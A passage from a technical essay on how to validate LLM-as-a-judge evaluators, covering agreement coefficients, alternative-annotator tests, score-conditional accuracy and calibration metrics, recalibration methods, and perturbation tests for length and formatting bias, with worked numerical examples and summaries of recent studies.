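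A kappa of about 0.5 also looks much better when compared with agreement between human experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts gave the same label 66% of the time on a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons with all three labels. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.49. By that standard, the best judges in Norman and colleagues' study agree with an expert about as well as another expert does.

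The judges' rankings depended heavily on the benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Part of the reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also measure different abilities, since MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct. Llama's kappa was 0.465 on MT-Bench and 0.283 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875.

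A judge's agreement with itself is separate from its agreement with people. A judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself perfectly on repeats of the same comparison. Norman and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated MT-Bench comparisons (alpha of 0.992), but changed its verdict 19% of the time when they swapped the order of the two responses.

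### Is the judge as good as another rater?

Comparing a judge with human raters requires some rule for deciding when it is close enough. *Judge's Verdict* applies such a rule to the judges that pass its correlation test. Three experts scored 1,994 answers against a known correct answer, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801. The researchers calculated each judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with each other:

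*z* = (κ_judge − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. Judges with a *z* between −1 and 1 count as "human-like", and there were 23 of them. Another four scored above 1, which means they agreed with the experts better than the experts usually agreed with each other. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts but a kappa of only 0.73, and its *z* of −1.55 meant that it failed.

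The weak point is σ, because three experts form only three pairs, and a standard deviation based on three numbers is very unreliable. The human figures were also recalculated for each judge, so Llama 3.1 8B got a *z* of −2.73 with a kappa of 0.730, while GPT-4o got −1.55 with a slightly lower kappa of 0.728. The finding that some well-correlated judges fail to match human labels is convincing, but the exact cutoff between passing and failing is not.

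Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares the judge with each rater individually. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each answer, whether that rater's label or the judge's is closer to the labels of the remaining raters. If they are equally close, both get credit. Let *J* be the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and *R* the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test shows that

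*J* > *R* − ε.

The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 answers. The allowance ε accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, which is generous enough that a judge can do clearly worse than an expert and still pass.

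Even so, judges often failed. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. Most passed on some tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries. Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped on SummEval. In repeated trials with three raters and 100 summaries, GPT-4o-mini went from beating none of the raters to beating 77% of them on average, while its Pearson correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Calderon and colleagues credit the examples with bringing the judge's distribution of scores closer to the human one.

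The SummEval results also show a weakness in measures of closeness. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the raters of the six models, at 0.54, but it was at least as close to the other raters as a randomly chosen rater on only 48% of the summaries. Mistral 7B reached 62% with a correlation of 0.12. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If most summaries get the same rating, a judge that gives every summary that rating will usually be close, even if it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one. Kappa and alpha correct for this, unlike the plain test.

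The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label every answer, which is rarely the case in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of answers and three human labels for each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. A judge passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that swapping it in increases disagreement by no more than a tenth.

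Omar and colleagues ran 18 judges on up to 20 data sets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each judge used the prompt that suited it best. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the judge. Every judge passed on the restaurant reviews, but on a data set about loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90, swapping in even the best judge cut it to 0.61. One image data set had ground truth as well as human labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

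A pass means little when the raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one near-random label with another barely changes agreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between AI outputs fall below that threshold.

### Substantial agreement and a false finding

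A judge can match a typical rater overall and still score some of the things it compares unfairly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics and the evalstats software package. Six language models scored every essay for writing quality, and their average score served as the judge. To check it, Arawjo compared the judge's scores on 30 essays per topic with the average of two trained raters' scores. The quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

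Many researchers would now analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them, but the human scores lead to a different conclusion. The judge's scores show a significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly. Trained raters scored all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.47). On average, the judge scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low, which created a gap of about 0.2 points between two groups that people rated almost equally.

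The same thing can happen when the groups are AI systems instead of essay topics. Scoring more answers averages out a judge's random errors but not a bias towards one system, so with enough answers even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Such a bias barely changes an agreement coefficient, because the coefficient pools all the answers. In the formula for weighted kappa, a shift of 0.15 points adds only about 0.02 to the squared differences.

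Higher agreement does not necessarily make this problem smaller. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges and scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when the weighted kappa or intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because less random error in a judge's scores makes significance tests more sensitive to its bias. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one case with a kappa of 0.81, the test still produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate stayed at 5% throughout for unbiased judges, but a researcher cannot tell from an agreement coefficient whether a judge is biased.

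Arawjo's remedy is to use the human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias separately for each group. In its simplest form, the corrected average for a group is the judge's average over all its answers plus the average of human score minus judge score over the labelled ones. This method, called prediction-powered inference, also takes into account the uncertainty that comes from having few human labels. Applied to the essays, it finds no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.31). How closely the judge tracks people still matters, because it determines how much its scores add to the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two, then *n* human labels among *N* answers are worth about

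*n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

labels. In the essay study ρ² was 0.42, so the 30 essays that people scored on each topic were worth about 47.

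## The case for score-conditional accuracy: each score means a known chance of being right

Suppose a developer wants to send an assistant's answers straight to customers when the judge scores them highly, and have a person check the rest. The right cutoff depends on how often answers with each score are correct. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, sending an answer unchecked does more good than harm on average only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. A developer who knows that 95% of answers scored 9 are correct, and 80% of those scored 8, can set the cutoff at 9. The developer could not choose this cutoff knowing only that the judge ranks answers as people do.

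Score-conditional accuracy is the share of answers with a given score that are correct. Developers can measure it on labelled answers and use it to estimate the chance that a new answer with that score is correct. They can also use it to estimate how many answers a system gets right without labelling them all. If the scores on 1,000 new answers correspond to chances that average 62%, about 620 of the answers should be correct. Both uses assume that a score corresponds to the same chance of being correct on the new answers as on the labelled ones.

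### Building the curve

The researcher starts with answers that have both a judge score and a reference label, ideally ground truth. The next steps are to group the answers by score, compute the share correct in each group, add a confidence interval and plot the shares against the scores. The ten invented answers give this result:

| Judge score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
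| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A, B | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 66% |
| 3 | C, D | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 66% |
| 4 | E, F | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| 5 | G, H, I, J | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which copes with small groups better than the textbook "plus or minus" rule. For *n* answers of which a share *p̂* is correct, it is

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

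with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The curve rises between 3 and 4 and is then flat, so answers this judge scored 5 were correct no more often than answers it scored 4. This can't be seen from the judge's correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. But four answers are far too few to establish that the curve is flat at the top. Even with 100 answers scored 5 and half of them correct, the interval would run from 40% to 60%. Researchers who care most about the highest scores can label extra answers with those scores without distorting the curve, because the share correct at each score depends only on the answers that received it.

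A judge that scores from 0 to 100 may give each score to only a few answers. Researchers then pool neighbouring scores into bands or plot the curve against score ranks.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

When a judge outputs probabilities, the curve shows whether it is calibrated in the strict sense. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define two widely used measures of how far a scorer falls short of that. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

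ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |conf_b − acc_b|.

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total, conf_b is the average probability in the bin and acc_b is the share correct. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each prediction:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability for answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better for both.

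The invented judge gives no probabilities, but someone might read its scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% chances of being right. The gaps from observed accuracy are then 25, 50, 25 and 50 points, and ECE is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.40. The Brier score is 3.25/10 = 0.325.

A judge that ignored the answers and output 30% every time would do better on both measures. Three of the ten answers are correct, so its ECE would be exactly zero, and its Brier score would be 0.21. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can reward a scorer for collapsing to the average in this way. The Brier score offers some protection, because it breaks down into three parts:

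Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's probability and its share correct. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share, so it measures how well the scores separate good answers from bad. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are correct. For the invented judge, the Brier score is 0.175 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.325. If the developer replaced the judge's scores with the measured shares of 0%, 0%, 50% and 50%, miscalibration would disappear and the Brier score would fall to 0.15. That is better than the 0.21 from always predicting 30%, because the scores contain useful information even though their scale is wrong.

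*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives a real example of ECE missing such a difference. It compares two ways of turning a judge's raw scores into the probability that a document meets a criterion. On 2,419 questions, both were well calibrated by ECE, but their Brier scores were 0.0225 and 0.0426. The reference labels were the judge's own yes-or-no answers, so the comparison does not measure agreement with people.

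ECE can also hide a badly calibrated group at the top of the range. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, and for 950 of them its probabilities are off by one percentage point. The other 50 get a probability of 98%, but only 58% of them are correct. ECE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.03, which looks excellent. But if a developer releases only the 50 top-scoring answers, 21 of them will be wrong.

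Tian and colleagues criticise ECE for this reason, and their results on the JudgeBench pairs include an example. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the lowest ECE of the 14 judges, at 11.8 points, but its stated confidence and accuracy differed by 63.5 points in its worst bin. DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same ECE, 12.1 points, but its largest gap was 40 points. The largest gap is also an imperfect measure, because the worst bin may contain only a few verdicts.

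Tian and colleagues propose a measure that uses only verdicts with very high or very low confidence, by default above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × share of verdicts in those ranges.

The metric rightly focuses on high-confidence verdicts, but its formula has no term for the confidence itself. A judge that is right on 80% of those verdicts gets the same result whether it reports 91% or 99% confidence. Publishing the share of high-confidence verdicts that are correct, along with the number of verdicts, would be more useful to a developer.

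### Yes-or-no verdicts and the base rate

When a judge only passes or fails answers, the curve has two points: the share correct among the answers it passes and the share correct among those it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* starts instead from the two probabilities in its formula for the pass rate: the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity *q*₀, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one.

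The correction comes from rearranging that formula, in which *p* is the observed pass rate and θ the true one:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀),

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 60%, this gives a true rate of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%. The size and direction of the error depend on the system's true rate. With the same judge, a true rate of 20% appears as 42% and a true rate of 90% appears as 84%, so a real difference of 70 points between two systems shrinks to 42. The observed rate is accurate only for a system with a true rate of 75%.

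The correction has a cost, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in the estimates. If people label *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge scores *n* new answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

With 100 labels of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, however many new answers the judge scores. Using the same 200 labels directly on the system's own answers would give about ±7 points. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge gives a narrower interval than human labelling alone only when both exceed roughly 85% and the system's true rate is not too far from 50%. None of the seven judges the paper tested against Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini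 was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A developer can also reuse one set of labels for many systems, as long as the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

A developer deciding whether to trust one passed answer needs a different probability, the chance that it is correct given that it passed:

Pr(correct | passed) = *q*₁θ / [*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)].

If half of all answers are correct, this is 0.45/0.60 = 75%. If only a tenth are correct, it is 0.09/0.36 = 25%. The judge is equally good in both cases, but in the second there are many more wrong answers for it to pass by mistake. Expressed as odds, a pass from this judge always triples the odds that an answer is correct, from 1:1 to 3:1 or from 1:9 to 1:3. The starting odds depend on the answers, so a curve that a researcher measured on easy questions will promise too much on hard ones. (The mix of labels changes kappa too, as the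 previous section showed.)

The same problem affects estimates of a pass rate. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are correct, including 90% of those the judge passes and 30% of those it fails. Now the judge scores new answers, of which only half are correct, and passes 60% of them. Applying the old curve gives an estimate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. Prediction-powered inference in its simple form adds the average difference between labels and verdicts, which is zero in the labelled sample, so its estimate stays at 60%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the true figure of 50%.

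That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. If the judge passes wrong answers more often when they are long, a change in typical length will change its specificity. A conference poster on the same method suggests estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and averaging the results.

### Scores that run high, and scores that run low

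Score inflation means that a judge gives higher scores than the reference labels support. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it in four small open models that rated the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. Depending on the model and data set, the models rated 45% to 67% of the passages higher than human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the errors were mild, such as rating an irrelevant passage as somewhat relevant.

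The models' confidence did not help identify these errors. On one data set, Google's Gemma-3-4B gave its "relevant" labels an average probability of 0.987 when they were right and 0.989 when they were wrong. A developer who kept only the high-confidence labels would have kept most of the mistakes.

Judges also tend to compress high scores into a narrow range. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This doesn't prove inflation, since a rejected response can still be good, but it leaves little room on the scale for better ones. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both responses the same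 score in 42.5%.

The scores were also unstable. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging several runs would help, but the researcher would then have to build the curve from averaged scores too.

Larger and newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. They rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The share that each judge found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, and 29 of the 33 judges gave lower scores than the workers on average.

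Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% of the responses and one fine-tuned judge accepted about 90%, yet each put roughly 60% of pairs in the same order as the workers. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points too high on average but still accepted 78.4% of the responses, because so many of its scores lay close to the cutoff. Each response had only one human rating, so some of the disagreement may be due to worker error, but random worker errors would not explain why the judges' pass rates differed so much on the same responses.

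Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked a judge on one half of the tasks and tested it on the other. When they picked the judge that ordered pairs best, the average error in the acceptance rate was 10.5 points. Picking the judge with the most accurate acceptance rate cut the error to 5.8 points and barely affected the ordering.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Developers also use models to check the individual steps of a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works towards an answer. The meaning of a verdict can change within a single solution. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts of sound or unsound with human labels on 594,690 steps from mathematics solutions. In the first fifth of a solution, the model marked too many steps as sound, by 2.7 percentage points. In the last fifth, it marked 59.9% of steps as sound, while the share was 92.1% in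 the human labels.

The judge flagged about 40% of the late steps, although only about 8% were unsound. Even if it had caught every bad step, no more than one flag in five could have been right. Its overall pass rate was about eight points too low, which doesn't show how unreliable its verdicts were on the late steps.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini how its pass rate differed from the human one, overall and by type of step, and had it regrade 1,000 other steps. The gap in the pass rate fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. But on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The feedback made the judge less strict but not much better at finding errors. On the original mix, a judge that passed every step would have been 91.6% accurate.

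The feedback can also make a judge's pass rate less accurate. On a balanced set of web-navigation steps, it moved GPT-5-mini's pass rate from within 0.4 points of the correct figure to 38.6 points off. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore advise checking that a judge is clearly biased before correcting it, and labelling a fresh sample afterwards to confirm that the correction worked.

Process reward models, which are trained to score partial solutions, tend to be too optimistic. Developers often read their scores as the chance that continuing from a given step will lead to a correct answer. Park and colleagues measured that chance by having a model complete each partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeded. The reward models' scores were often too high, especially when a weak model was solving the problem or the problem was unusually hard. This is partly because success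 depends on which model finishes the solution, and the scorer does not get that information. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) still describe leading process reward models as often poorly calibrated and optimistic.

The error matters when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a chance *C* of at least one correct solution is

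*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

A score of 0.5 implies that a system needs 7 attempts for a 99% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If the true probability is 0.1, it needs 44, and 7 attempts give it only a 52% chance. Park and colleagues note that picking the best of a fixed number of attempts doesn't depend on the scores' exact values, because any rescaling that preserves their order leads to the same choice.

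### Recalibration

Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, starts with the average label at each score. Whenever a higher score has a lower average than the one below it, the method merges the two groups. Suppose 7s, 8s and 9s are equally common, and 60% of the 7s, 50% of the 8s and 80% of the 9s are correct. The method merges the 7s and 8s at 55% and leaves the 9s at 80%. For the ten invented answers, fitting it to correctness turns scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 0%, 0%, 50% and 50%, while fitting it to the human ratings turns them into 1, 2, 3 and 4.

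Quantile matching, the method that Subasic and colleagues prefer, uses the formula

*g*(*j*) = *F*_H⁻¹(*F*_J(*j*)).

*F*_J(*j*) is the share of judge scores at or below *j*, and *F*_H⁻¹ gives the human rating at the same percentile. In the invented data, 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and the human rating at the 60th percentile is 3, so a 4 becomes a 3. A 5 is at the 100th percentile and stays a 5, even though people gave the four answers that the judge scored 5 an average of 4. Quantile matching is meant to reproduce the overall distribution of human ratings, while isotonic regression estimates the average human rating for each judge score.

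Recalibration works best when the scores already rank correct answers above wrong ones. *EviGen* (2026) describes a model that checks steps in clinical reasoning. It almost always scored correct steps above faulty ones, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.780. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, reduced the ECE to 0.028. The test's faulty steps were deliberately introduced, though, and mistakes that models make naturally may be harder to detect.

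Subasic and colleagues tested 17 methods on five data sets of human ratings. Fourteen produced a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores. Quantile matching reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Rank agreement with people stayed the same, at a median of 0.494 for Spearman's ρ and 0.450 for Kendall's τ-b.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of labels. For methods fitted in one go, using all the available labels instead of a tenth lowered the error by only 4.3%. More flexible methods need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends a simple linear correction with about 100 labelled answers, and finds that a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution does better with 1,500.

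All the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own scoring criteria. A 4 on one prompt can mean something different from a 4 on another, so no single conversion fits every prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise advises fitting separate corrections for each domain and each quality the judge scores.

Correcting the average can also compress the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Isotonic regression raised the jury's scores so that their average matched the experts', but the maximum was still 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

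The choice of which quantity to recalibrate also matters. After isotonic regression, nearly all of Lyu and Thompson's judges had average scores within 0.003 points of the workers' average. But counting recalibrated scores of 7 or more as acceptances gave acceptance rates that were typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Suppose a judge gives the same score to four responses that people rated 4, 6, 8 and 8. Recalibration changes all four scores to the average, 6.5, which is below the cutoff, although people accepted two of the responses. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

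Matching the overall acceptance rate proved little about the judges, because a constant estimated from the labelled responses did about as well. The recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variation is noise in those ratings, so that figure understates how well the judges track quality. Even so, the scores were of little use for predicting whether a particular worker would accept a particular response.

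The term "well calibrated" sometimes describes a weaker property. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applies it to two Claude 3 models that judged search results, because most relevant results scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones at most 0.4. This shows that the scores separate relevant from irrelevant results well, but not that results with a score of 0.8 are relevant 80% of the time. The Claude judge's own estimate of search quality was biased even after isotonic regression, and the researchers corrected it with a small set of human labels.

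### Two answers with the same score

Answers I and J in the invented data both scored 5, but answer I is correct, while answer J is wrong and padded. Any recalibration that uses only the score must give them the same new value, because *g*(5) is a single number. If the judge had scored J above I, a monotone map could at best have given them equal values, because it never puts a lower score above a higher one. More labels would give a better estimate of how often a 5 is correct, but would not show which of the two answers to trust.

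Separating them requires information beyond the score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the judge's underlying score *Z*_J as a function of the human one, *Z*_H, and of measurable features *X* such as length:

*Z*_J = β*Z*_H + γ*X*, so *Z*_H = (*Z*_J − γ*X*)/β.

They estimate β and γ from a small set of human ratings. Suppose β is 1 and the judge gives half a point more than people would for every extra 100 words. If J is 200 words longer than I, the correction lowers J's score by one point relative to I's. Ma and colleagues use the reward model's internal activations in a similar way, so two partial solutions with the same score can get different estimates.

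These corrections can change the order of answers, so they can fix errors that a monotone map can't, but they can also introduce new ones. A correct answer that needed the extra 200 words would lose the same point as J, because the correction reflects how length affects the judge on average. The correction can also adjust only for features someone has chosen to measure.

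## The case for perturbation tests: the score stays put when only length or format changes

A judge that gives long answers higher scores may be biased towards length, or it may be right. Long answers often cover more of the question and contain more facts, so people tend to prefer them too. Collecting more answers does not show which explanation is correct, because length and quality will rise together in the new ones as well. Testing for bias requires changing an answer's length without changing its content, then checking whether the score changes.

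A perturbation test changes one feature of an answer, such as its length or format, and checks whether the judge's score stays the same. The best argument for it is that correlation, agreement and score-conditional accuracy are all measured on unaltered answers. If the good answers in a test set are also the long ones, a judge that scores almost entirely by length will correlate well with human ratings, match many human labels and give its top scores mostly to correct answers. Its weakness appears only when longer answers aren't better, for instance when a model pads a weak answer.

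Answer J in the invented data is such a case. The judge gave it 5 and people gave it 3, but that gap proves little by itself because this judge is generally lenient. Suppose an editor cuts J's repetition, and the judge and the raters score the shorter version. The judge's score drops to 4 while people still give it 3, so the padding had raised only the judge's score, by a full point. Spearman's ρ changes little, from 0.94 with the padded J to 0.99 with the short one, and most researchers would accept either value.

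### From the edit to the estimate

The researcher chooses a feature and edits it, then checks that the edit preserved the content. Simple rules can insert blank lines or repeat sentences, but lengthening a passage so that it still reads well usually takes a language model. Dev and colleagues, whose Judge Reliability Harness automates much of the process, had GPT-4o mini make the edits and Gemini 3 Pro verify them, and then people reviewed the results. The reviewers accepted the edited texts for three benchmarks unchanged. For the fourth, which consists of transcripts of AI agents at work, they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts into which the model was supposed to insert a violation.

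The judge then scores the original and the edited version with the same prompt, preferably several times. People should rate both versions too, because form can affect how useful an answer is. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a judge that rewards them may simply agree with its readers. The quantity to estimate is therefore

excess effect = average change in the judge's score − average change in people's ratings.

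For J's padding, it is (5 − 4) − (3 − 3) = 1. If the judge compares answers in pairs, the researcher shows it the original and edited versions together and checks whether it picks the edited one more often than people do.

A perturbation test also needs edits that should change the score, because a judge that gives every answer a 5 never reacts to padding or layout. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of edit, with GPT-4o reviewing 508 papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For edits that should lower a score, the study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the changes lean in one direction. For edits that should not matter, it used an equivalence test, which a judge passes only if the data show that its average change lies within a margin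 set in advance. An ordinary significance test would not suit these edits, because with a small sample it can easily miss a large effect.

GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when papers were damaged. When key details of a paper's methods were missing, its overall rating fell by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. Its soundness score did not change, while its presentation score fell by a tiny but statistically significant amount. If GPT-4o had been given only invariance tests, its stable scores would have looked like robustness.

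GPT-4o also acted as a meta-reviewer, scoring each paper together with its reviews and the authors' reply. In that role it gave damaged papers *higher* scores. Under a plain prompt, exaggerated claims, missing methods, and typos with disorganised text each raised the score by 0.32 to 0.36 points. Such different kinds of damage are unlikely to have the same effect on scores, so the cause could be something common to all the edits, such as GPT-4o having rewritten the text. However, the same rewriting did not raise scores when GPT-4o reviewed papers without the reviews and reply.

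### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature of an answer usually makes other changes too, such as fixing typos, tidying the grammar and smoothing the tone, and a judge may reward them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, control for this by rewriting each text a second time to restore the original feature. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original.

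Let *W* be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. Let *R*(*y*) be the score of answer *y*, and Re(*y*, *w*) the rewrite of *y* that sets the feature to *w*. The target is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[*R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0))],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the same answer with and without the feature. For an answer that has the feature, the estimated effect is

δ = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)),

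and for an answer that lacks it,

δ = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over all answers estimates the ATE. Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so a side effect of rewriting, such as corrected typos, raises both scores and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a feature that should have no effect at all: whether the review starts with a vowel. They put typos in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that did start with a vowel. GPT-4o, the rewriter, corrected the typos even though its instructions were to change nothing else. The scores came from a reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to output a score directly. Two of the reviews got these scores:

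| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if opening with a vowel lowered the score. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the clean one, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites for each review gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is about right. In the full data set, the double-rewrite estimate also stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates drifted further away.

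The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o has to fix typos as readily when it adds the feature as when it removes it. The effect of those changes must also simply add to the effect of the feature:

*R* = *R*₁(*W*, *Z*) + *R*₂(ξ),

where *Z* is everything the rewriter leaves alone and ξ is what it changes by accident. (The score also depends on the prompt, omitted here.) A judge that forgave typos in long answers but not in short ones would violate this.

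The assumption about direction is less likely to hold for length, because a model tends to add details when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. These unintended changes run in opposite directions, so they don't cancel, and the estimate will include the effect of the extra details on the score. The content check is therefore still needed after rewriting twice.

For leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing existing long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also tested a reward model designed to remove an earlier model's length bias, and found that it had improved less than the simple comparison implied. The method is cheap, at roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. However, it measures only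 how the edits change the judge's scores, so calculating the excess effect also requires separate data on how people respond to the same edits.

### Five features that people also judged

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, supplied the human side. They used double rewriting to build pairs of answers that differed in one of five features:

- length, where the edited answer says the same thing in more words
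- structure, where it turns prose into a list
- jargon, where it uses technical terms without need
- sycophancy, where it flatters the user or agrees too eagerly
- vagueness, where it replaces a few specific claims with many general ones

Vagueness is the odd one out, because a vague answer has lost content. An edit that adds it should lower the score.

There were 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then calculated two rates for every model. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the edited answer. What they call miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the majority of the three people, so it has nothing to do with probabilities:

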